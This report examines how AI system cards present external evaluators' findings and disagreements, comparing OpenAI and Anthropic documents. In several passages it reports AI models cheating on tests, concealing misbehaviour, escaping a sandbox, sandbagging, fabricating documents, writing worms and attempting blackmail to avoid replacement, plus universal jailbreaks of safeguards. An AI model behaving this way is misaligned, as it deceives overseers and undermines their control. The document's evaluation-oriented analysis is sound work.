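# How Model Documentation Should Report Disagreement Between AI Developers and External Evaluators

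## What external evaluators do and how they can disagree with developers

The developers of the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, publish documents about what their models can do and how dangerous they might be. The best known is the system card (some companies call it a model card), which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, in which they argue how large the risks from their models and practices are.

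The developer has editorial control of both documents, so it decides what goes into them. It also wants to sell the model, which gives readers good reason to want a second opinion from an external evaluator. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its model or reviews its evidence and reasoning. Sometimes the evaluator disagrees with the developer, accepts only part of what it wrote, or gives no verdict. How much of this readers can find out depends on who wrote the text and who could cut it.

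### Who the evaluators are, and their two jobs

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund most of its work, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free model access from them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developer to pursue unintended goals. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, specialises in biological risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, are government bodies that do related work. The field is small and some of these organisations have ties to each other. For example, METR lists the UK institute as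 both a partner and a funder.

External evaluators test models and review developers' arguments about them. For a test, the developer gives the evaluator access to the model, usually through an API (an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model), and the evaluator runs tasks and records what happens. Most outside evaluations have taken this form, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A review may involve no new tests. The reviewer checks whether the evidence is sound and whether the developer's conclusion follows from it. For its updated review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Other reviews draw on much less material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026)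 used only the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight".

Testers and reviewers disagree with developers in different ways. A tester may get a number that contradicts the developer's but have no opinion about the overall risk. A reviewer may find a gap in the developer's argument without being able to measure how much it matters, and has to trust that the developer answered questions honestly.

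Evaluators also disagree about what their job should be. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she finds developers' current claims too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own views. Vague claims limit disagreement, because an evaluator can contradict a claim only if it is specific enough to be wrong. Apollo's design might help with this if it pushes developers to write more precise claims.

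### Five kinds of disagreement

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A developer is about to release a model. Its safety policy contains a capability threshold for hacking, that is, a level of ability at which the policy calls for further action. The draft system card reports that the model solved two of ten hard hacking tasks, and concludes that it is below the threshold. An external evaluator ran the same ten tasks and saw the model solve six. The two sides could now disagree about any of the following:

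- The facts: the developer reads the evaluator's logs and counts four solved tasks, because it thinks the model got through the other two by way of a bug.
- The method: the developer gave the model one attempt at each task, and the evaluator thinks a real attacker would make a hundred.
- The support: the evaluator suspects that the model is indeed below the threshold, but thinks ten tasks are too few to show it.
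- The conclusion: the developer puts the model below the threshold and the evaluator puts it above.
- What to do: both put the model above the threshold, but the developer wants to release it with a filter on hacking requests and the evaluator wants someone to test the filter first.

Disagreement about the support for a conclusion is the easiest to overlook, because an evaluator can think the published evidence or reasoning does not establish the conclusion and still agree with it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, agrees that there was little risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging human work in ways that lead to catastrophe, but adds that some of the reasoning might be overconfident. Summarizing the review as "METR agrees with Anthropic" would be accurate but would omit the concern about overconfidence.

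An evaluator can also agree with one of a developer's conclusions and disagree with another. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold" by then. Reporting only that METR agreed, or only that it disagreed, would be misleading.

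An evaluator may also reach a hedged conclusion, one that holds only under stated conditions, such as restricted access, too little time, or a model that may have recognised the test. In the invented case, the evaluator might write that it found no sign of dangerous hacking ability in three days of testing through an API. If the developer repeats this without mentioning the time limit or the API, it presents a narrow finding as a broad one. The evaluator never agreed that the model was safe, and it left open what more testing time, or a version of the model without safeguards, would have revealed.

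An evaluator can also decline to reach a conclusion. It may have found the evidence too poor to support the developer's claim, or it may have had no view, so a refusal shows neither agreement nor hidden disagreement. Readers can easily take it for agreement, though, in a system card where every other paragraph ends in a reassuring result. An early example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes. OpenAI wrote that the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR was then part of, had not been able to fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and had not seen the final version, and that it would need to do both "before a reliable judgment" was possible. OpenAI could truthfully have written only that outside experts had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, but most readers would then have assumed that the tests found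 none.

### From a test result to the published page

Before testing begins, the developer and the evaluator sign an access agreement that sets what the evaluator may see, for how long, and what it may publish. These terms can keep a finding such as the six solved tasks from reaching readers. The agreement may give the developer a publication veto, which is the right to stop the evaluator's report from appearing, or a redaction right, which is the right to remove specified kinds of information from it. Anthropic had a publication veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. The terms on access can matter just as much. With two days instead of two weeks, the evaluator might have seen two tasks solved instead of six, and there would have been no disagreement to publish. Timing also gives developers some influence, since, as Charnock and colleagues point out, they may be more willing to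 commission one-off reviews when they expect good results.

During the test, the main worry is which version of the model the evaluator has. Developers often keep changing a model until its release. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, also see an incentive for developers to swap versions deliberately, so that one does well in the evaluation and customers get a more useful one. In either case, the developer can reply that an older version solved the six tasks. That may be true, but readers cannot check it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works.

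The evaluator then normally sends the developer a private report. Much disagreement disappears at this stage, often for good reasons. The developer may rerun its own test with more attempts, get six, and correct the system card. An earlier draft of the 2025 sabotage review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. METR explained that Anthropic's final report had dealt with many of the points raised. This is how a review should work, but readers know about the earlier issues only because METR mentioned them in a footnote.

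The developer then comments on the findings. It can point out factual errors, and it may have a right of reply, which lets it have its answer published with the criticism. Its comments can also weaken a finding. "Solved six of ten tasks" might become "showed some ability on a subset of tasks", which is still accurate but no longer contradicts anything. Readers can judge this risk better if the evaluator describes what changed. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, reported that they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change any conclusion.

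Redaction can do similar damage. Suppose the developer removes the number of attempts per task, saying it reveals how to get the most out of the model. The report would still give the evaluator's result of six, but it would no longer explain why the developer got two. This would be a material redaction, meaning one that removes information on which the evaluator's conclusion depends. Charnock and colleagues want developers to have a narrow right to remove sensitive details, but no right to remove findings because they are unfavourable. They also want evaluators to indicate which redactions affect their conclusions.

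A developer may be able to withdraw even at this late stage. When METR ran a pilot assessment of several companies in early 2026, it offered each of them a silent exit, which meant a company could withdraw without anyone disclosing that it had taken part or left. Four companies appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but readers cannot tell from the list whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

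An evaluator's findings may appear in its own report, in a few sentences of the developer's system card, or in both. If they appear only in the system card, the developer chooses what to say about them. Stating only that a review took place can be worse than saying nothing, because readers may assume the review went well. Both documents can also change after publication. Evaluators update their reports, as METR did with its review of the February 2026 risk report, and developers can edit their system cards. If an evaluator corrects a count of six tasks to five, or adds a finding, a system card that quotes the first version will be out of date until the developer edits it.

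### What each side stands to lose

An evaluator needs the developer's permission to do its work. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. METR has openly said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it has sometimes held back an unflattering claim when the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful author drops claims that are hard to defend, but outsiders can't see what standard METR applied.

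In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR's finances give it a stronger claim to independence. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and according to METR's *Updates* it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial condition, but it is less clear that it meets the operational one, since a developer that disliked a report could choose not to share its next model.

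METR may also have some incentive in the other direction, because its donors presumably worry about AI and could be pleased by alarming findings. But METR judged the catastrophic risk in question to be low in both its October 2025 and November 2026 reviews of Anthropic, so this effect is probably weak.

Developers fear leaks. Bucknall and colleagues say developers have reason to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), architecture, training methods and training data. A company may hide its data to keep an advantage over competitors or to protect itself from copyright claims. Evaluators try to reassure developers. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), for example, describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for work on unreleased models. Even so, METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for access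 to public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Evaluators may also withhold test questions from developers, because questions a developer has seen can end up in the training data, and the test then measures memorization. When an evaluator withholds the disputed tasks, even a factual disagreement is hard to settle.

Developers also worry about legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's forensic report on a data breach. A candid report on a developer's safeguards could likewise end up in a lawsuit. Developers also risk bad publicity, for instance if evaluators find that a monitoring system the company publicly praised has missed things. As long as evaluation is voluntary, developers that invite scrutiny take risks that competitors can avoid by declining it. Developers therefore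 have legitimate reasons to want control over what evaluators publish, but they can also use that control to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't tell the two uses apart.

### From informal pilots to published assessments

METR's first projects with OpenAI and Anthropic had almost none of the formal arrangements described above. In May 2024, because people had mistaken it for an official watchdog, METR published a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, asking readers not to regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, without the access needed for a proper evaluation. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would influence a release. The public would have learned of any disagreement between METR and OpenAI about GPT-4 only if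 OpenAI had chosen to disclose it.

Since then, METR has published a series of reviews under its own name. It previously had to submit certain reports for approval, but the companies in its early 2026 pilot had no right to approve the public report. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. Developers have given up less control over the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

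## How current system cards present outside testers' conclusions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is about 80 pages long and covers METR's evaluation of the model in one paragraph, on page 66. OpenAI wrote the paragraph, labelled it as its own summary and linked to METR's full account. By contrast, METR (2026) wrote that it drafted the text about its tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that Anthropic could then review and edit the draft, and that METR approved the published version. METR (2026) described the same procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2.

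Anthropic's procedure gives the evaluator more say, since METR can presumably refuse to sign off on wording that misrepresents it. OpenAI's makes it more obvious whose words the reader is getting. The passages also differ in how much they disclose about each test:

| Model and tester | Who wrote the passage | Version, time and access | Verdict or results | Tester's own report | Developer's reply |
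|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6: METR | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol; no time or access given | Verdict | Linked | Offers an explanation for the model's cheating |
| GPT-5.6: UK AI Security Institute, on alignment | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol with its full reasoning; no time given | Results, plus an overall judgement of unclear authorship | No link | None |
| GPT-5.6: UK AI Security Institute, on safeguards | OpenAI | Several rounds, with an inside view of the safeguards | Results, plus a prediction of more jailbreaks | No link | Reports work on fixes |
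| GPT-5.6: Apollo Research | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol; no time or access given | Verdict relative to earlier models | No link | None |
| GPT-5.6: four unnamed organisations, on safeguards | OpenAI | More than a month, with an inside view of the safeguards | Neither | No link | States that it fixed every finding |
| Claude Opus 5.5: METR | METR, subject to Anthropic's edits | Ten business days through an API | Assessment of two claims about the speed of AI research | Same text on METR's site | Could edit the draft |
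| Claude Mythos 5.2: METR | METR, subject to Anthropic's edits | An early snapshot, through an API | Hedged verdict | Same text on METR's site | Could edit the draft |

OpenAI gives a start date and a rough duration for the four organisations it does not name, but gives neither for METR, Apollo Research or the UK institute. Readers can follow the link to learn what access METR had, but for Apollo and the institute they have only OpenAI's description.

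### OpenAI's summary of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The measurement failed for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, because the model kept cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, mostly from other evidence, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

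METR published its post on June 26, about two weeks before OpenAI's card, so the two accounts can be set side by side:

| METR's post | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|
| The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested in the same setup | An "unusually high" detected rate |
| Three estimates, from about 11 to more than 270 hours | No figures, but a statement that the result depends on how cheating is treated |
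| None of the estimates is a robust measurement | Kept |
| The model would not enable fully automated AI R&D | Kept |
| The model does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement | Left out |
| The verdict rests on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities | The verdict rests on other evaluation results and incident reports from OpenAI |
| The model's bad tendencies included concealing misbehaviour | Left out |
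| If a later model showed far fewer such tendencies, METR could become more worried | Left out |
| Ordinary testing before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade monitoring | Left out |
| OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post | Left out |

OpenAI's paragraph is accurate about the central measurement, and readers learn from it that the test did not really work. Leaving out the estimates is defensible, since METR itself did not trust them. Quoting only the 11-hour estimate from METR's standard method would have been much worse. But "not robust" could describe a far milder problem than an estimate that varies more than twentyfold depending on how cheating is treated.

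OpenAI's summary slightly changes the grounds for METR's verdict, which may just be a result of shortening it. METR did discuss incidents inside OpenAI, but as evidence about the model's behaviour and OpenAI's ability to catch it. Its verdict about automated research relied partly on the long-term trend, extrapolated from earlier models. OpenAI's wording makes the verdict sound more closely tied to observations of this model.

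The omission of the Critical threshold matters more. OpenAI's safety policy has two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI claims that no GPT-5.6 model reaches High for self-improvement. METR judged the model against full automation and against Critical, the higher level. A model can fall short of Critical and still be High, so METR's verdict gives OpenAI's claim only limited support. OpenAI never wrote that METR agreed with it about High, but it placed METR's verdict at the end of the section arguing for "below High" and left out the reference to Critical that would have alerted readers to the mismatch.

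METR's warning about later models is most useful to readers of the next card. METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse. A model that misbehaved much less might be better, or it might have learned to avoid detection. The question came up again within months. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the card for that model, published in September, reports that Apollo found a much lower rate of data falsification than with Sol, and that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Someone who had read only OpenAI's summary, and not METR's warning, would probably count the first finding as good news and the second as a separate problem, rather than reading them together.

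OpenAI also put its reply inside the summary. Directly after METR's finding about cheating, OpenAI adds a sentence beginning "We believe" that attributes the behaviour to better instruction following and to training for persistence. This explanation may well be right, but OpenAI introduces the paragraph as a summary of METR's report, so a quick reader could take the explanation for METR's. METR had offered a different partial explanation, that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

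On the next page, OpenAI reports that the UK institute caught GPT-5.6 Sol attempting to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR, however, had never seen a higher cheating rate in a public model. The two evaluators used different tasks, so both may be right, but OpenAI does not comment on the difference between their results. Disagreement between two evaluators is informative in much the same way as disagreement between an evaluator and a developer, and readers can miss it just as easily when the developer summarises each evaluator separately.

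### METR's text and Anthropic's summaries

For Claude Opus 5.5, the same comparison finds no differences in caveats, because METR's post is the final text from the system card. METR set out to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR added that it had not tried to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed the model's alignment. The caveat about thresholds rules out the misreading that readers could take from OpenAI's layout.

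Readers can't see what Anthropic changed, though. METR's approval of the final text is good evidence that it contains nothing METR thinks false, but weaker evidence that METR would have chosen the same emphasis had it written the text alone.

Anthropic also opens its cards with a summary in its own words, which can omit caveats. For example, in the summary for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that on automated AI research the model was well below the level of the company's human engineers and on the expected trend of improvement, and that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion".

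METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but it would have needed more hard tasks to find one. METR did call its results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, so Anthropic's phrase has a basis. But results that set no upper bound are also consistent with a model well above the trend, and METR relied on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic to rule that out. METR concluded that the model was likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier projects spanning multiple weeks. This is a weaker claim than "well below", because a model could fail at such projects and still come fairly close to a human engineer on shorter work.

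An evaluator's evidence can also come mostly from the developer. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this information with its own tests over ten business days. This approach was reasonable given the limited time, and METR was open about it. But agreement between METR and Anthropic is weaker evidence than it appears, because if Anthropic's benchmark scores were misleading, both would probably be wrong. The same applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR relied on OpenAI's scores after its own measurement failed.

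### Which model the results describe

OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a card reporting results from the wrong version of a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had drafted a review of the card when he realised that many of the results labelled "o1" were not from the released model. He noticed because o1 often scored worse than its predecessor, o1-preview. Mowshowitz recounts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that a pseudonymous OpenAI employee explained that OpenAI had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development), which was worse at following instructions. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the final model, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

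This error made the model look safer than it was. These tests are meant to show whether a model is too dangerous to release, and a weaker checkpoint is more likely to pass. The employee's reassurance that the released model was better than the card suggested adds to the concern, because a more capable model is more likely to fail.

The card also did not make clear which version the outside testers had. Mowshowitz assumed from METR's strong results that METR had tested the final o1, but he could not tell which version members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network had used when they compared o1's safety with an older model's. OpenAI did include METR's other caveats, so readers could judge how far to trust its result. The card reported that METR did not regard the result as a good upper bound, and that around 70% of the failures METR observed were probably spurious, for example because the model misused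 its tools.

Some cards have since become clearer about which version of a model outside testers evaluated. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 was more precise about this than METR's own report on the model, as Sato, who works at METR, acknowledged when a reader asked which version METR had tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR dated its observations to September 23 and identified the snapshot as the one it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

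Those observations were almost seven weeks old when Anthropic published the card on November 9. By then, METR had finished its independent assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information, and METR refers readers of the older text to that assessment. Without this pointer, the passage would still have been accurate, but readers would have mistaken a September opinion, formed with limited access, for METR's current view.

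Two products can also share a model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to all users, and Claude Mythos 5.2, for which organisations must apply, as the same underlying model. Fable has stronger protection against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. METR's findings about capability should mostly apply to both products, but the results of an outside test of one product's safeguards would not.

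A card may also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3 and has a public change log. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. People who read the card on launch day will have missed this important caveat, but the log shows that OpenAI added it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its documents, has only one date for each card. For Gemini 4 Argon it reads "Updated 13 October 2026", which does not show what changed.

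### Government testers

The GPT-5.6 card presents the UK AI Security Institute's results in OpenAI's words and in several places: its cyber tests around page 55, its work on alignment and monitoring on pages 66 to 68, and its attacks on the safeguards on page 77. According to the walkthrough in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 likewise covers METR in section 2.3.6 and the UK institute in section 6.5.7. Sorting by topic makes sense for a developer, but a reader who wants to know what outsiders thought of the model has to gather their conclusions from different sections.

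The results on page 77 are the most serious. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to help with something its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests without being redesigned for each one. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked on fixes for the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

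The first two pages give no hint of this. In them, OpenAI calls the safeguards its "most robust yet" and says it reproduces and mitigates jailbreaks as people report them "so that gaps are addressed". It adds that if an attacker completes one step towards harm, the safeguards will still stop the model from allowing severe harm. On page 75, OpenAI says it wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to find a universal jailbreak.

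This doesn't strictly contradict page 77, because the safeguards can be OpenAI's best so far and still break within hours. The institute also had help that real attackers lack: it could see the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy, and live feedback on what the filters had flagged. Even so, OpenAI's confidence that the safeguards will prevent severe harm is hard to reconcile with jailbreaks that worked on long hacking tasks, and OpenAI does not discuss the tension. One sentence about the institute's results in the opening summary would have given readers a much better understanding of the safeguards.

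OpenAI also varies in how clearly it identifies whose judgement it is reporting. In the cyber section, it clearly attributes the verdict to the institute, which "judged" the model capable of attacking at least small company networks with weak security, once it already had access. OpenAI adds that real networks are larger and more complex than the test environment. In the alignment section, it writes that the institute's results "represent" no indications of targeted alignment failures, minor indications of covert sabotage, and indications of attempted cheating, which could be either the institute's grading or OpenAI's. The results could also be summarised less favourably. When the institute placed the model in situations where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued in only about 1% of cases, but in 76% of those it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it to the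 user.

Anthropic's summary of the cyber tests of Claude Opus 5 also makes it unclear whose conclusion is being reported. It lists five of Anthropic's own evaluations "alongside" the UK institute's tests on simulated networks, then says that "testing shows" the model to be stronger than Opus 4.8 and weaker than Mythos 5. The institute may have reached the same conclusion, but readers can't tell from this wording whether it did, found something slightly different, or made no comparison.

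A government tester may also run out of time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI stated that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that its own external red-teaming campaigns (organised attempts to break them) had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the UK institute could not verify the final configuration, and says that the public has only OpenAI's word for it. The latter claim is a little too strong if OpenAI did use outside red-teamers, but it is fair to say that the most credible tester could not confirm the fix. The same problem arose with o1, but here it concerns safeguards, where a late change can matter as much as a new model.

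Some government results have been missing from system cards altogether. OpenAI's o1 card mentioned consulting the UK and US institutes but did not include their evaluations. The UK institute does publish in its own name, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is its first public analysis of trends in the models it has evaluated since November 2023. But a trend analysis cannot replace an account of each model that readers could compare with the developer's paragraph.

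### Testers without names

Four private organisations, which OpenAI does not name, attacked the GPT-5.6 safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI describes their access in detail and states that it mitigated all their findings before launch. It does not report how many universal jailbreaks they found, how serious these were, or whether the organisations agree that the fixes worked. The UK institute's results, on the next page, are much less tidy, and the four organisations' own accounts might have differed from OpenAI's summary.

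xAI, the developer of Grok, has relied on anonymous testers for a conclusion. In its 2025 model card for Grok 4, xAI (2025) acknowledges that the model's cyber abilities are a significant step up from earlier models. It then adds that "third-party testing" shows the model to be below a human professional at carrying out complete attacks. The reassuring half of the sentence thus rests on a tester whom the summary does not identify.

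Anthropic names METR and the UK institute but not all of its external testers. Anthropic reports in its summary for Mythos 5.1 that during external testing "a partner" saw the model exploit a vulnerability in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the incident. It rated the severity as low, but readers do not learn whether the partner would have rated it higher.

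Google has had this problem for longer. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, gives a timeline of the April 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in its *Open Letter Background Information*. According to the timeline, Google did not answer a magazine's direct questions about whether the UK institute had been involved, and the first model card did not mention external testing. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without identifying them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the company wide discretion, committing it to involve external parties only "where required or appropriate".

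Meta's documents have changed more. Fortune reported in 2025 that its Llama 4 model card was about as short as Gemini 2.5 Pro's and drew similar criticism from safety experts. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* places the documentation for Meta's later model, Muse Spark, in a newer phase of reporting, in which developers are much more explicit about thresholds and external evaluations.

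Leaving a tester anonymous can be reasonable. A small security firm, for example, may not want the attention or may have other clients to think about. But Mowshowitz, writing about Gemini 3, points out that known testers could confirm the basic facts in the developer's account as soon as it appears, and could say they had no overwhelming objection to the release, even if their full reports took longer. If a developer misdescribes an anonymous tester's findings, the tester can correct the record only by first revealing that it did the testing, which its contract may forbid.

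## Advice against release and rejected recommendations: Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss

Developers have sometimes published a named evaluator's objections in their own documents. In May 2025, Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. In August 2025, OpenAI listed recommendations about its gpt-oss models that it had decided not to follow. In a different kind of case, in February 2026, Apollo declined to give any verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had to decide how to report that.

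### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to look for blind spots in its own alignment testing. Apollo received an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and tested how able and willing it was to commit sabotage. Most tests gave the model a goal to pursue "at any cost", in situations where deception could help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reproduces Apollo's summary of the results. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future instances of itself, or tried to write self-propagating worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It could also deliberately underperform on a test if it learned that a high score would prevent its deployment.

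Apollo found that the worms and hidden notes would probably not have worked, and it did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. The snapshot was also worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. But Apollo found the rates of scheming so high that it wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

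Anthropic's reply comes straight after the quotation and is clearly its own. Anthropic mostly agreed with Apollo. It had seen similar behaviour itself and called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful system prompts (the instructions a business gives the model before a conversation begins).

While investigating this fault, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to training because it doubted that the omission was the only cause. The changes seem to have helped. For example, when a system prompt asked the model to help sell sham medical products, early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude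 models.

Anthropic also criticized the tests because none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, and details like a company called "SocialMedia Co." were plainly artificial. These are good reasons not to read Apollo's rates as estimates of how often the model would scheme in ordinary use, but weaker reasons to dismiss the comparison with other models, since Apollo largely followed methods from its earlier work.

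Anthropic acknowledged that Apollo had not tested the final model before its release on 22 May. It believed, based on its own tests of similar scenarios, that the model's behaviour was "now roughly in line with other deployed models". Apollo later compared the two versions, with Anthropic's permission. In *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), published on 19 June, it reported significantly lower rates of scheming in the released model.

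Apollo's advice was about an early version of Claude Opus 4, as Fortune (2025) correctly reported two days after the release, so a reader on release day could not conclude that Anthropic had released the model against that advice. The only evidence that Apollo's concerns had gone away came from Anthropic, and not all of it was reassuring. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reported that the final model took extreme actions to preserve itself more often than earlier models did, although it described such actions as rare. In one contrived scenario, the model learned that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails it read described the replacement as sharing its values. Apollo did not design this scenario, but the result makes "roughly in line" seem somewhat optimistic.

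Several readers thought Apollo should have assessed the model again. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not rehired Apollo for the final evaluations, but added that companies that admit no risks at all are far worse. *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a LessWrong post, argues that a second external assessment would have been nearly as valuable as the first, because a conspicuous fault can hide subtler ones and people may then blame it for everything. The post agrees that the release was quite unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk.

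The argument for a second test seems right, particularly as Anthropic had conceded that obedience to system prompts did not explain all of Apollo's findings. Anthropic could not simply have run the tests itself, because Apollo had not shared the full details of its evaluations, as Anthropic (2025) disclosed later that year in its pilot report on sabotage risk. But Apollo already had the tests, so rerunning them would presumably have been much quicker than the original assessment. Anthropic did not explain in its reply why it had not arranged a second test.

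The reply also did not address Apollo's advice against internal deployment. Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4 before its release. According to the Anthropic report, another Claude model reviewed more than 95% of roughly 15,000 coding runs from the first week of internal deployment, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. These precautions were sensible, but readers can't tell whether staff were using the snapshot that worried Apollo, or whether that week came before or after Apollo's advice.

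Anthropic corrected the card on 16 July and 2 September 2025, both after Apollo's comparison, but left unchanged the statement in the passage on Apollo's tests that it has no results for the final model. Unfortunately, this omits a result that was favorable to Anthropic, and a one-line update would have resolved the main question the passage leaves open.

### No verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo also tested Claude Opus 4.6, receiving one early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic had published the card by 6 February, when it made its first correction, so Apollo had less than two weeks before publication.

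Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a paragraph that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and the paragraph includes a warning not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

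This last sentence is useful because it keeps readers from mistaking a lack of bad findings for a pass, as does OpenAI's caveat about the outside tests of GPT-4.

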